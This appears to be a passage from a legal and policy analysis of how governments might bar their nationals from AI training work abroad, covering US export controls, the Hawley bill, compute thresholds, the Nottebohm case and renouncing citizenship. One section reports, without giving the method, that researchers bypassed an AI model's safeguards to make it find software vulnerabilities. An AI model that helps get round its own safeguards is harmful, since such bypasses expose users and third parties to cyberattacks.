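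An American who wants to continue restricted chip work can apply for a licence. For companies from the restricted countries, BIS starts from a presumption of denial, so it normally refuses unless the applicant makes a good case. It considers applications individually in some situations, such as when an item outside paragraph (c)(2) could do the same job. It takes account of the level of technology, the customers, the applicant's compliance plans, and existing contracts. Although the rule formally requires permission, its effect on most technicians at an advanced Chinese factory is close to a ban.

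### Enforcement against individuals

A person who wilfully breaks the export-control law can go to prison for up to 20 years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does investigate individuals. According to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, federal prosecutors charged three people in March 2026, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China illegally. The report also lists 65 individuals and companies convicted after BIS investigations in that fiscal year, though some of these cases involved smuggling guns and drones to Mexico.

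The best-known chip cases concern goods and software, not Americans' labour. BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million for exporting chipmaking equipment and Cadence Design Systems $95 million for exporting chip-design software and hardware. Kharon (2026) reported that almost every case in a run of penalties in early 2026 involved items sent to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Exyte paid $1.5 million because its Chinese business had "caused" violations involving equipment for SMIC. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million for Unlicensed Transfers to China's SMIC* (2026) treats the settlement as part of a trend towards punishing conduct other than exporting. But Exyte is a company, and the case involved goods that US export rules already covered.

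There is no well-known case of an individual being penalized for chip work under paragraph (c)(2). That does not prove there has been none. BIS also sent 455 warning letters in fiscal year 2025, and a warning can end a matter without a public case. Another possible explanation is that companies withdrew their American staff in October 2022, before there was anyone to prosecute. That would be good news for a home state whose citizens work for companies with American business to protect. The rule's record is less useful for predicting what would happen if an engineer and a foreign employer both refused to obey.

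### The subjects on Congress's list

BIS can use section 744.6 to restrict work abroad only in the areas listed in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the government control the activities of U.S. persons, "wherever located", that relate to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, whole plants for making chemical weapons ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and certain foreign services. In 2018 the last category covered only military intelligence services. In December 2022, two months after the chip rule, Congress widened it to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services".

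Neither chips nor AI is on this list, so BIS presented its chip rule as a notice about possible support for weapons. BIS could restrict Americans' work on a foreign training run under the same Act only if it connected the run to a listed weapon or to a foreign military, security or intelligence service. In May 2025 it issued a policy statement on controls that may apply to chips and other goods used for AI training. A ban based only on a run's FLOP count would need a new law or a different existing one.

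BIS could argue that an advanced model might help someone design a biological weapon, much as an advanced chip might help someone simulate a nuclear explosion. The chip rule gives it a precedent for acting on a possible use. But the Act refers to activities relating to "specific" weapons and services, and an engineer's lawyer could argue that Congress meant identifiable weapons programmes, not every technology that might one day help one. The lawyer's argument would be strongest for a civilian laboratory in a friendly country with no known link to any weapon. The chip rule does not face the argument in its strongest form because it targets countries whose military programmes the US government already treats as a threat.

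### The 2024 proposal

In July 2024 BIS proposed to use the wider power Congress had given it. Its main proposal would require Americans to get a licence before supporting certain foreign armed forces, intelligence services, and activities it called "military production". A companion proposal (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) covered foreign security services.

BIS planned to keep the broad definition of support, which includes employment. An American engineer at a private laboratory could therefore need a licence if they knew their work might help one of the foreign armed forces concerned, even if no intelligence service was involved. The proposal would exclude published information, fundamental research, purely administrative services and some work for the US government. It would still not cover an American training a consumer chatbot for a company with no military or security customers,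 however large the training run.

The public could comment until 27 September 2024. As of 13 August 2026, BIS had not adopted the main proposal, and section 744.6 still contained the older, narrower restriction on military intelligence. An American who helps a foreign army with AI may still need permission under other laws, such as the arms regulations on defence services.

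## US rules and bills that already reach citizens' AI work abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau behind the 2022 chip rule, has not banned Americans from AI work abroad, but it has explained when its weapons controls apply to that work. A Senate bill would forbid almost any AI research for a Chinese employer, even if the research has no military use.

### The May 2025 statement on AI training

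On 13 May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the end of a Biden-era rule on exports of advanced AI. The same day, it published its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The statement is mostly about chips, but under one paragraph a U.S. person may need a licence for any "contract, service, or employment" that they know may assist AI training for a party headquartered in China, Macau or another country under US arms restrictions.

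A person needs a licence only if they also know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This condition appears in the sentence that introduces the list of activities, not in the paragraph about employment. Summaries that omit it make the statement sound like a general restriction on AI jobs with Chinese companies.

For example, an American at a Malaysian cloud company might prepare data for a Chinese retailer that is training a shopping assistant. The American knows the work helps train a Chinese company's model but has no reason to expect a military use, so the work needs no licence under the statement. It would need one if the American learned that the retailer will also supply the model to Chinese military intelligence. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so ignoring obvious signs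 is no defence.

The statement has no FLOP threshold. Coverage depends on what a model is for, so the statement covers a small model built for a weapons programme but not the largest civilian model in the world. It also depends on where the party behind the training has its headquarters, regardless of where the computers are.

The statement interprets existing rules and creates no new offence. But the bureau warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" these uses, even if nobody had broken the regulations. A company might therefore move Americans off a project well before any of them needed a licence.

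None of this helps a government that fears an accident with a civilian model. The engineers may believe they are building a research assistant, and that may be what their employer intends.

### What Senator Hawley's bill would ban

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S. 321) on 29 January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. The bill's ban would apply to research whether or not it is linked to weapons.

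The ban applies to a "United States person", which means citizens, permanent residents, American companies, universities and research institutions. It also includes any person or company they control, so a Singaporean company controlled by an American would have to obey. That goes beyond nationality jurisdiction, because the company is not an American national. Unlike the definition in export-control law, this one leaves out foreigners who are only visiting the United States.

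A United States person may not intentionally conduct AI research or development in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The ban also covers work anywhere in the world for, on behalf of or in collaboration with a Chinese "entity of concern". These entities include every university and laboratory organised under Chinese law, every company headquartered in China, and every company whose shares trade mainly on an exchange there. An American doing AI research in London for a company listed mainly in Hong Kong would break the law, as would one doing it at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing.

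American courts presume that statutes apply only within the United States, but they would readily apply this one abroad, because a ban on research by Americans "within the People's Republic of China" would otherwise make no sense.

The bill's definition of AI covers learning systems, but also any software or process that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", collect data or interact with people. That would include a program that schedules trains on the Shanghai metro. The bill has no compute threshold, no licensing procedure for research, and no exception for published science or safety work.

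The research ban also gives nobody time to leave. Other parts of the bill would start months after enactment, but the research ban has no starting date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the President signed the bill. The maximum prison terms differ too:

| Ban | Start | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Importing AI technology from China or exporting it there | 180 days after enactment | 20 years |
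| AI research in China or with Chinese entities | On enactment | None |
| Holding a stake in, or lending to, certain Chinese AI entities | One year after enactment | 20 years |

The 20-year prison term mentioned in press reports therefore applies to the trade bans, not the research ban. An individual who broke the research ban could be fined up to $1 million. They would also lose federal licences, contracts, grants and benefits, and would be barred from receiving federal financial assistance for five years.

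An engineer in China could still face prison under the export ban, which covers transfers of AI technology within China as well as to it, and treats know-how as technology. An engineer who explained an unpublished training method to colleagues in Beijing might wilfully break that ban just by doing the job. Share options could also be prohibited, because the ban on holding a stake covers derivatives and similar contracts. The stake ban applies only if the employer does AI work and also assists China's policy of military-civil fusion, helps to develop surveillance, or is implicated in human rights abuses.

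The bill would add the research offence to the list of "aggravated felonies" in immigration law, although the offence carries no prison term. A permanent resident convicted of it could be deported, while a citizen who did the same work could face financial penalties.

The government could also sue for three times its losses, a civil fine of up to $1 million and a court order to stop the work, which it could seek even if a violation was only threatened. But it would have to sue in a district where the person "resides, is found, or has an agent". An engineer who lives in Shenzhen and has no agent in the United States meets none of these conditions until they return. The court order would therefore work better against an American who was about to leave than against one who had already left.

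### The critics' case and the bill's fate

Gupta and Reddie (2025) point out in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill's definition of AI covers practically all software. They also argue that the import ban would disrupt American laboratories because they depend on free software that Chinese engineers have contributed to, including PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building neural networks. An American who published code openly might break the export ban when someone in China downloaded it.

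Gupta and Reddie report that 19 per cent of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while 10 per cent of Chinese ones have an American co-author. If both percentages count the same joint papers, the gap shows only that China publishes almost twice as many AI papers in total. The figures do not support Gupta and Reddie's inference that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse. The 19 per cent figure does suggest how much American research the ban could interrupt.

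Their objection about enforcement is more serious for any stop order. The Justice and Commerce Departments have only small teams to monitor compliance in American technology hubs, and the government employs few people who understand AI. If officials struggle to follow research in San Francisco, they will find it even harder to learn who does what at a laboratory in Hangzhou.

A defender of the bill could answer that many of these faults lie in the drafting. Congress could limit the ban to large training runs, exempt published research and add a licence, and still regulate Americans' work abroad. Gupta and Reddie expected the bill to need heavy changes before it could pass. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, but Congress has not enacted it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

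No 2026 bill seems to deal specifically with Americans employed by foreign AI laboratories. Recent proposals have focused on companies. In April 2026, for instance, Representative Bill Huizenga drafted a bill that would have the government consider sanctions on Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models by querying them in bulk (Bloomberg Government, *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms*, 2026). Full sanctions on a laboratory could also force out its American staff, because such sanctions normally bar Americans from providing services to the target.

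### Compute thresholds in the investment rules

One set of federal rules already combines FLOP thresholds with duties on Americans abroad. The US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) restricts investment in Chinese companies that develop advanced chips, quantum computers and AI. The rules took effect on 2 January 2025 and apply to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, to American companies and to anyone in the United States.

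The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* sorts AI investments partly by the computing power used to train the company's model:

- Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the investment is prohibited.
- Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, it is prohibited if the training data is mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.
- Above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the investor must notify the Treasury if no prohibition applies.

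Some intended uses matter regardless of the amount of computing. For example, an investment is prohibited if the Chinese company intends its AI system for military use or mass surveillance.

Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second together perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 29 days. The draft superintelligence treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which the same chips would reach in under three days.

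The rules also cover Americans who invest other people's money. The US Treasury's *Knowingly directing an otherwise prohibited transaction* bars Americans from using their authority at a foreign company to direct or approve a deal they know would be prohibited for an American. Officers, directors and others with executive responsibilities have this authority, even if they share it with a group.

An American partner at a fund in Toronto can avoid a violation by staying out of the deal completely. The partner must not take part in approving or recommending it, review, edit, approve or sign the documents, or negotiate with the Chinese company. The fund can then go ahead with the deal. Mondaq's *US Law Will Widen Constraints on Outbound Investments* advises Canadian and other foreign funds with American principals to adopt written recusal policies.

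An engineer who works only on one training run would get no more help from recusal, the formal act of stepping aside, than a technician gets under the chip rule. The investment rules do not treat such an engineer as an investor, and they exempt shares that an employee receives as pay. An American can therefore help train a model at a Chinese company in which another American is not allowed to invest.

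In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The Treasury must issue new regulations by about March 2027, and the existing ones apply until then, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). The Act extends the provision on Americans directing foreigners' deals to cover deals that an American could make but would have to report. Lawyers are unsure what this requires, but Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 Updates* (2026) presumes that an American who directs such a deal will have to notify the Treasury.

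### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The Treasury set its thresholds through a public rulemaking that lasted more than a year. In June 2026 the Commerce Department moved much faster against the AI company Anthropic by sending it an is-informed notice.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

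On 12 June Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. For two weeks this requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, including any who had helped to build the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and it shut off both models for everyone.

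Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the letter's two legal grounds. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick used that regulation, which covers a few listed countries, to restrict access by foreigners from every country, a step Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

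The letter also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users never see the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

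Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. He found the legal framework at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, such as information needed to build cyberattack tools. The letter, however, named the two models rather than a category of answers. He argued that Congress should set standards and a procedure if the government is going to switch such models on and off.

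The facts were also in dispute. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, compared the flaw to making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked what evidence supported the decision and whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the Act requires for emerging technologies.

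Lutnick allowed some access to Mythos on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported technique and promised the government early access to future models. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, had sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the department's powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court decided whether the directive was lawful.

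Anthropic won a separate case about a different power. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk, and the President had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In August Judge Rita Lin held that the Pentagon had acted illegally, as NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". But the ruling came six months after the first measures, and a stop order that takes that long to overturn may keep an engineer away for an entire training run.

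Commerce could send a similar letter to an American engineer abroad. If officials read the existing rules as loosely as they did in June, they could apply them to work on almost any capable model. The engineer might be less willing to comply than Anthropic, an American company with most of its business within the government's reach.

### Which law could support a stop order

The government might want Americans to leave a foreign project because the model might cause a catastrophe, even though nobody intends to use it as a weapon. The Export Control Reform Act is a poor basis for such an order because civilian AI is not on its list of activities that the government may control. The Act's separate power over emerging technologies, which Lutnick used in June, covers exports and transfers of technology. That power might stop an engineer from sharing a secret method learned in California, but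 not from doing new work with the foreign laboratory's own methods.

A President could instead use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions. The President must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The Act then allows the government to forbid Americans to deal in property in which a foreigner has an interest. That power could cover a contract to work for a foreign laboratory, and sanctions on the laboratory would make it illegal for Americans to keep working there.

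The Treasury's investment rules began under the same Act, so the government has already used emergency powers to apply FLOP thresholds to Americans abroad. That precedent helps the case for ordering citizens to stop work on AI training abroad, but the investment rules concern rival states that might exploit AI for military or intelligence purposes. The government would find it harder to describe a civilian laboratory in an allied country as an extraordinary threat, especially if American companies were training similar models at home.

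Emergency powers also have an exemption that export controls lack. The Berman Amendment bars the President from using them to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and artworks. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked a government attempt to ban TikTok. Legion argued in its complaint that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

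The exemption would probably protect an engineer who sends a finished paper to a foreign laboratory. It is less likely to protect a job there, because under the Treasury's sanctions rules it covers only material that already exists, and an engineer is paid to help make something new. The exemption is harder to apply when the engineer's main product is code. If a court regarded code as informational material, it might allow the engineer to sell code abroad but not to take a job writing it, and the sale and the employment would be difficult to separate.

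A new Act of Congress would avoid these problems. Congress could state that the law applies to Americans abroad, set a compute threshold and make catastrophic risk the reason for the ban. Officials would not need to treat a civilian project as a weapons programme, and engineers could find out in advance what the law forbade. The Act would still have to comply with the Constitution, including its protection of free speech.

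### A model clause

A short version of such a law might read:

> No national of the United States may, in any country, knowingly design, operate or improve a covered training run without a licence. A run is covered if it uses, or its developer plans for it to use, more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, counting any earlier training it builds on. The Secretary of Commerce shall grant a licence if the run's safeguards make a catastrophe very unlikely. This section does not apply to publishing research, testing a model for dangerous abilities, or clerical and maintenance work. A person already doing work that requires a licence when this section takes effect has 14 days to stop or apply for one.

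A hypothetical American software engineer works at a private laboratory in Singapore that has no military customers. The engineer maintains the programs that divide a training run among 10,000 chips, which together perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. The laboratory plans a run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which will take about 87 days, and the engineer has seen the plan.

Current law does not restrict this engineer's work. The May 2025 statement applies to parties based in China and other restricted countries, and only when the model will be used for a weapon or military intelligence. The investment rules do not cover ordinary employment, and even S. 321 would not apply unless the laboratory worked with a Chinese entity.

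The clause would apply to the engineer, because keeping the chips working together is part of operating the run and the engineer knows its planned size. The laboratory could not avoid the clause by dividing the run into four stages below the limit, because paragraph (2) adds them together. An American colleague who manages the payroll could stay at the laboratory.

The 14-day grace period is a bigger problem. If the law took effect on day 20, the run would have used about 6.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by then. By the end of the grace period it would have used almost 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the engineer could lawfully have helped it past the limit. Congress could shorten the period or let people use it only to hand over their work. A handover is fairer to colleagues, but it would help the laboratory finish without the engineer.

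The engineer might apply for a licence and point out that Singapore's government has reviewed the project. Paragraph (3) would still require the Secretary to judge the safeguards, so the laboratory would have to share confidential details with a foreign government. If the laboratory refused, the engineer would have to stop, however safe the training run was.

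## Who can be covered: dual nationals, permanent residents and people who renounce

The model clause applies to any "national of the United States". That includes an engineer working abroad who was born in Boston, left as a baby and never went back. The clause doesn't cover a teammate who holds a US green card and owns a house in California, and it stops applying to citizens once they renounce their citizenship. Whether a state may cover a different group of people depends on how international law defines a national.

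### How states decide who their nationals are

The first article of the Hague Convention of 1930, whose full title is *Convention on Certain Questions Relating to the Conflict of Nationality Law*, lets each state decide under its own law who its nationals are. Other states must recognise that decision if it is consistent with treaties, custom and generally recognised principles. Few states joined the Convention, and the United States did not, but lawyers treat this rule as general law.

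Some states give nationality to almost everyone born in their territory, and others give it to their citizens' children wherever the children are born. A baby can therefore acquire two or three nationalities without anyone applying for them.

Spiro (2019), in *Nottebohm and ‘Genuine Link’*, finds only one clear limit in the older customary law, a ban on naturalising people without their consent. Several Latin American countries once passed laws that automatically made foreign residents citizens after a certain period. The United States protested, and those governments backed down. The same rule would stop a state from declaring every foreign graduate of its universities a citizen and then ordering those graduates to leave a laboratory abroad.

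### The Nottebohm judgment

Friedrich Nottebohm was born in Hamburg in 1881 and moved to Guatemala in 1905, where his business prospered. In October 1939, a month after war broke out in Europe, he applied for the nationality of neutral Liechtenstein, where one of his brothers lived. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment, *Nottebohm Case (Second Phase)* (1955), he asked Liechtenstein to waive its three-year residence requirement and agreed to pay fees of 37,500 Swiss francs. He became a citizen within days and went back to Guatemala. In 1943 Guatemala detained him as an enemy alien, handed him to the United States for internment and expropriated his property.

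Liechtenstein sued Guatemala on Nottebohm's behalf. When a state takes up its national's complaint against another state as its own, lawyers call it diplomatic protection. The International Court of Justice refused to hear the claim by eleven votes to three. Its *Judgment of 6 April 1955* described nationality as a legal bond based on "a genuine connection of existence, interests and sentiments". Nottebohm had lived in Guatemala for 34 years and had hardly any connection with Liechtenstein, so Liechtenstein could not rely on his nationality against Guatemala.

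The Nottebohm judgment may help the home state more than the engineer who left Boston as a baby. The engineer would have a good defence to a stop order if every use of nationality required a genuine connection, but the majority said they were deciding only whether this claim was admissible against Guatemala. They left Liechtenstein free to treat Nottebohm as its citizen. They also observed that nationality serves above all to fix a person's rights and obligations under the law of the state that grants it, and a duty to obey a stop order would be such an obligation.

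The host state could fairly object that an order to leave a laboratory on its territory is not really an internal matter. But Liechtenstein sought compensation and the return of property from Guatemala, while a home state that fines its own citizen at home asks nothing of the host state. The objection becomes stronger if the home state then requests evidence or extradition on the basis of a purely formal nationality.

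Spiro argues that the genuine link was never a general rule, even for diplomatic protection. An industry body for investment migration published his paper and has an interest in that conclusion, but he has good evidence for it. In the *Flegenheimer* case of 1958, a commission set up by Italy and the United States doubted that the Court had meant to set a general rule. In 2006 the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body, read the judgment as limited to its facts. The Court also drew its reasoning from disputes about people with two nationalities, whereas Nottebohm had only one, since he lost his German nationality when he naturalised.

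In April 2025 the EU's highest court struck down Malta's sale of citizenship to investors. The European Commission had relied on the genuine link from *Nottebohm*, but the judges based their decision on EU law. In *Why bother with legal reasoning?* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Martijn van den Brink criticises almost everything else about the ruling but thinks the judges were right to avoid *Nottebohm*, which concerned whether other states must recognise a nationality, not how a person acquires one.

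Judge John Read of Canada, dissenting in *Nottebohm*, pointed out that China, France, Britain and the Netherlands had huge numbers of citizens abroad, many of whom had never set foot in the home country. Most states still regarded them as part of the body politic. A home state could argue that its engineers abroad are part of it too, although Criddle would want the state to let them vote.

### The dual national

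Under Article 3 of the Hague Convention, each state whose nationality a person holds may regard that person as its national. The home state and the host state can therefore both treat the engineer born in the host state as a national. Article 4 bars a state from giving one of its nationals diplomatic protection against another state whose nationality that person also holds. Under that rule, if the home state fined this engineer, the host state could not take up the case.

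Under Article 5, if the engineer is a dual national working in a third country, that country must recognise only one of the two nationalities. It may choose the nationality of the country where the engineer habitually and principally lives, or that of the country with which the engineer seems most closely connected.

Some international tribunals have softened Article 4 by asking which nationality is dominant, based on where the person lives, works, has family and takes part in public life. In case A/18 (1984), the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal allowed people with both nationalities to claim against one state if their dominant nationality was that of the other. An engineer's lawyer could argue by analogy that only the state with the closer tie should be able to give orders about the engineer's work.

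Criminal law gives this argument little support. Deen-Racsmány (2007), in *Active personality and non-extradition of nationals in international criminal law*, reviewed the few sources on the point and found that they generally treat all of a person's states of nationality as equals. Under a draft convention that scholars at Harvard published in 1935, based on a large survey of state practice, a second nationality likewise does not limit the first state's power to prosecute.

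The best-known example is *Kawakita v. United States* (1952). Tomoya Kawakita was born in California to Japanese parents and held both nationalities. During the Second World War he worked in Japan for a private company that used American prisoners as labour, and he abused some of them. An American jury convicted him of treason, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. As Deen-Racsmány notes, the Court did not ask which nationality was dominant and recognised only one defence, that Japan had compelled him to act as he did. This resembles Solicitor General Beck's argument about conflicting commands in *Cook v. Tait*. On this reasoning, an engineer would have a defence if the host state had conscripted them into an AI project, but not if they had simply taken a job there.

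Treason is an awkward precedent for such an order, though. Courts often justify jurisdiction over treason by the threat to the state, and nobody thought beating prisoners was acceptable in Japan. Ordering someone to give up lawful work in the country where they were born and have always lived is harsher and interferes more with the host state. International law probably permits it, but a legislature would have good reason to exempt people in that position.

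It could do so in two ways. One is to let officials decide whose ties are too weak. Many people asked the US State Department to waive the fee for renouncing citizenship for "accidental Americans", who are citizens by birth but live abroad and have no meaningful ties to the country. The department refused in its *Schedule of Fees for Consular Services* (2026), saying that researching each person's claim would be unduly burdensome. If that research is too burdensome for settling a fee, officials are unlikely to manage it in the middle of a training run.

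A fixed rule would be quicker. For example, the law could exempt anyone who has been a national of the host state since birth and has lived there for the past ten years. The laboratory could use the exemption to keep some of its staff, but the home state has the weakest claim over these people.

The problem of dual nationals hardly arises for some states. China's nationality law does not recognise dual nationality, and a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and voluntarily takes another nationality automatically loses the Chinese one. If China followed its own law, it could not use nationality as the basis for ordering a Chinese-born engineer who had settled in California and become an American to stop work.

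### The permanent resident

Under US export controls, an Indian citizen with a green card needs the same licence as a US citizen to repair a restricted chipmaking tool in Shanghai.

The United States probably wants to cover permanent residents for a practical reason. An Indian engineer with a green card may have learned the trade in the same American laboratory as an engineer from Ohio, and if the rule covered only citizens, an employer could send the Indian engineer instead. But this reason doesn't entitle the United States to regulate permanent residents while they are abroad, and Section 410 mentions only nationals.

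Other countries' criminal codes have also covered acts abroad by residents as well as nationals. Deen-Racsmány's 2001 survey lists Australia, Denmark, Finland, Israel, Norway, Sweden and Vietnam among them. The UN's 1988 convention on drug trafficking also lets a state prosecute foreigners who habitually live on its territory for offences they commit elsewhere. This practice gives some support to the American rule, especially for a resident who goes abroad on a short assignment and then comes home, but much less for someone who moved to Singapore three years ago and still has a green card.

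The usual justifications for nationality jurisdiction also fit permanent residents badly. They cannot vote in federal elections, so Criddle's argument from self-government does not cover them. They also do not owe the permanent allegiance on which the *Blackmer* judgment relied. A stop order to a resident could also involve a third government. If the United States ordered an Indian citizen to leave a laboratory in Singapore, India could ask why the United States was telling an Indian national where to work.

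A home state has a less contentious option, because it controls who may live on its territory. It could cancel the engineer's residence permit if the engineer stayed on the banned project. The engineer would lose the right to return but would not become a criminal for working in Singapore. This would have little effect on someone who never meant to go back. That person can also give up US permanent residence by sending in a form, without the interviews a citizen must attend to renounce citizenship.

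### The former citizen

Suppose a ban on work abroad takes effect on 1 March. An engineer ignores it, renounces citizenship on 1 June and keeps working until 1 September. In October the home state charges the engineer, who is by then a foreigner.

The Harvard draft clearly allows the home state to prosecute the engineer for the work done between March and June. Under the draft, a state may prosecute someone who was its national when the offence took place, because liability persists after the nationality ends. Deen-Racsmány agrees, since otherwise an offender could escape prosecution by changing nationality. The home state cannot rely on nationality for the work from June to September, when the engineer was a foreigner working abroad.

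The draft also allows a state to prosecute someone who became its national only after the act. Britain and Australia used such a rule to try suspected Nazi war criminals who had settled there. Critics object that it applies criminal law retroactively. The High Court of Punjab refused to let Indian courts try a man who had since become Indian for something he did abroad as a Pakistani national. The objection is very strong for AI work, because a German who lawfully helped to train a large model in 2026 and became an American in 2028 would have had no reason to look up American law at the time of the work. A sensible statute would cover only people who are nationals when they do the work, as the *Bribery Act 2010* does with its "close connection" test.

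Could the home state ignore a renunciation made only to escape the order? Deen-Racsmány suggests that international law should not recognise a change of nationality aimed at obstructing an international criminal prosecution, but she was writing about the International Criminal Court, which tries genocide, war crimes and similar offences that are illegal whatever the offender's nationality. An engineer who renounces in order to do lawful work in future is not escaping liability for anything already done. Dutch courts once went further and convicted men who had lost their nationality by joining the Waffen-SS, reasoning that the law had to presume they acted as Dutchmen. But those cases depended on an oddly drafted wartime decree, and Deen-Racsmány does not treat them as a general rule.

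### How an American renounces

The usual way to renounce US citizenship is to swear an oath before an American diplomatic or consular officer abroad. According to the State Department, the applicant has two interviews and takes the oath in person at the second. The officer must be satisfied that the applicant is acting voluntarily and understands the consequences. The consulate then sends the papers to Washington with a recommendation, and officials there decide whether to approve a Certificate of Loss of Nationality. On 13 April 2026 the fee fell from $2,350 to $450. About 4,661 people a year apply for the certificate, according to Fox News' *State Department cuts fee to renounce US citizenship by 80% to $450*.

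An engineer therefore cannot receive a stop order and give up citizenship the same day. If the renunciation is approved, the loss of citizenship normally takes effect from the date of the oath. But if the engineer resumes work on the training run right after the oath and the US government later refuses the certificate, the engineer will have remained a US citizen throughout and will have breached the order by resuming work.

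The exit tax can cost far more than the fee. It applies to people with a net worth of at least $2 million, people whose average US income tax over the past five years exceeded roughly $200,000, and people who cannot certify that they have complied with US tax law for five years. There are exceptions for some people who were dual nationals from birth. The tax also covers green-card holders who give up their status after holding it in at least eight of the past fifteen years.

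The law treats those who owe the tax as if they had sold nearly everything they own on the day before they left. About the first $900,000 of gain is exempt. Suppose an engineer owns shares in the foreign laboratory that cost $500,000 and are now worth $5 million, and has no other large assets. The gain is $4.5 million, of which about $3.6 million is taxable. At the top capital gains rate of 20 per cent, the bill is roughly $700,000, even though the engineer has sold nothing. The engineer can postpone payment by giving the tax authorities security and paying interest. Still, a senior researcher with shares in a private laboratory may lose less money by leaving the job than by renouncing citizenship.

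A former citizen also needs permission to visit. The Reed Amendment of 1996 bars entry to people who renounced to avoid tax, but the government has hardly ever used it. It does not cover people who renounced to avoid a ban on their work, though Congress could add them. Renunciation also does not cancel earlier tax debts or criminal liability, so an engineer who broke a stop order before renouncing could be arrested on a later visit.

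### Gerald Yin and AMEC

One prominent executive changed nationality after the 2022 chip rule. Gerald Yin was born in Beijing in 1944, took a doctorate in Los Angeles, and worked for Intel, Lam Research and Applied Materials. In 2004 he founded Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Shanghai company that makes machines for etching chips. AMEC's annual report for 2022 listed him as a US citizen. The 2023 report omitted his nationality, and the 2024 report, published in April 2025, listed him as Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Outburst! Yin Zhiyao, chairman of the domestic chip equipment giant China Micro* (2025).

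On 8 January 2026 AMEC announced that he planned to sell 0.046 per cent of the company's shares, about 7 per cent of his holding. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports that the filing attributed the sale to his return to Chinese nationality and the need to pay related taxes. Those taxes may well include the US exit tax, which applies to wealthy people who renounce their citizenship.

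AMEC did not say in its annual report why Yin had changed nationality. Yicai Global reports widespread speculation in the industry that he did so because of the American rule. The speculation is reasonable, because an American chairman could have needed a licence each time he approved a shipment of etching machines to an advanced Chinese factory. But Yin is in his eighties, was born in China and has run a company there for two decades, so he may have had other reasons to want a Chinese passport, and China would not have let him keep his American one.

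His American colleagues seem to have changed roles instead. In August 2023 AMEC announced that three US citizens would stop researching its core technology, citing "work adjustments". In 2024 two more, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, stepped down as core technical staff, and Ni also gave up his vice-presidency. Shen, in *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*, reports that the company cited "personal reasons" and that both men remained employees. The company did not mention the chip rule. If the rule was the cause, these five kept their jobs by avoiding the restricted work, as the Bureau of Industry and Security had suggested.

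### Could a state refuse to let its citizens go?

A home state that expected engineers to renounce their citizenship might try to stop them. Britain once held that people born as its subjects remained subjects for life, and its navy took such men off American ships even if they had become Americans. Spiro writes that rival claims to the same people helped cause conflicts including the War of 1812.

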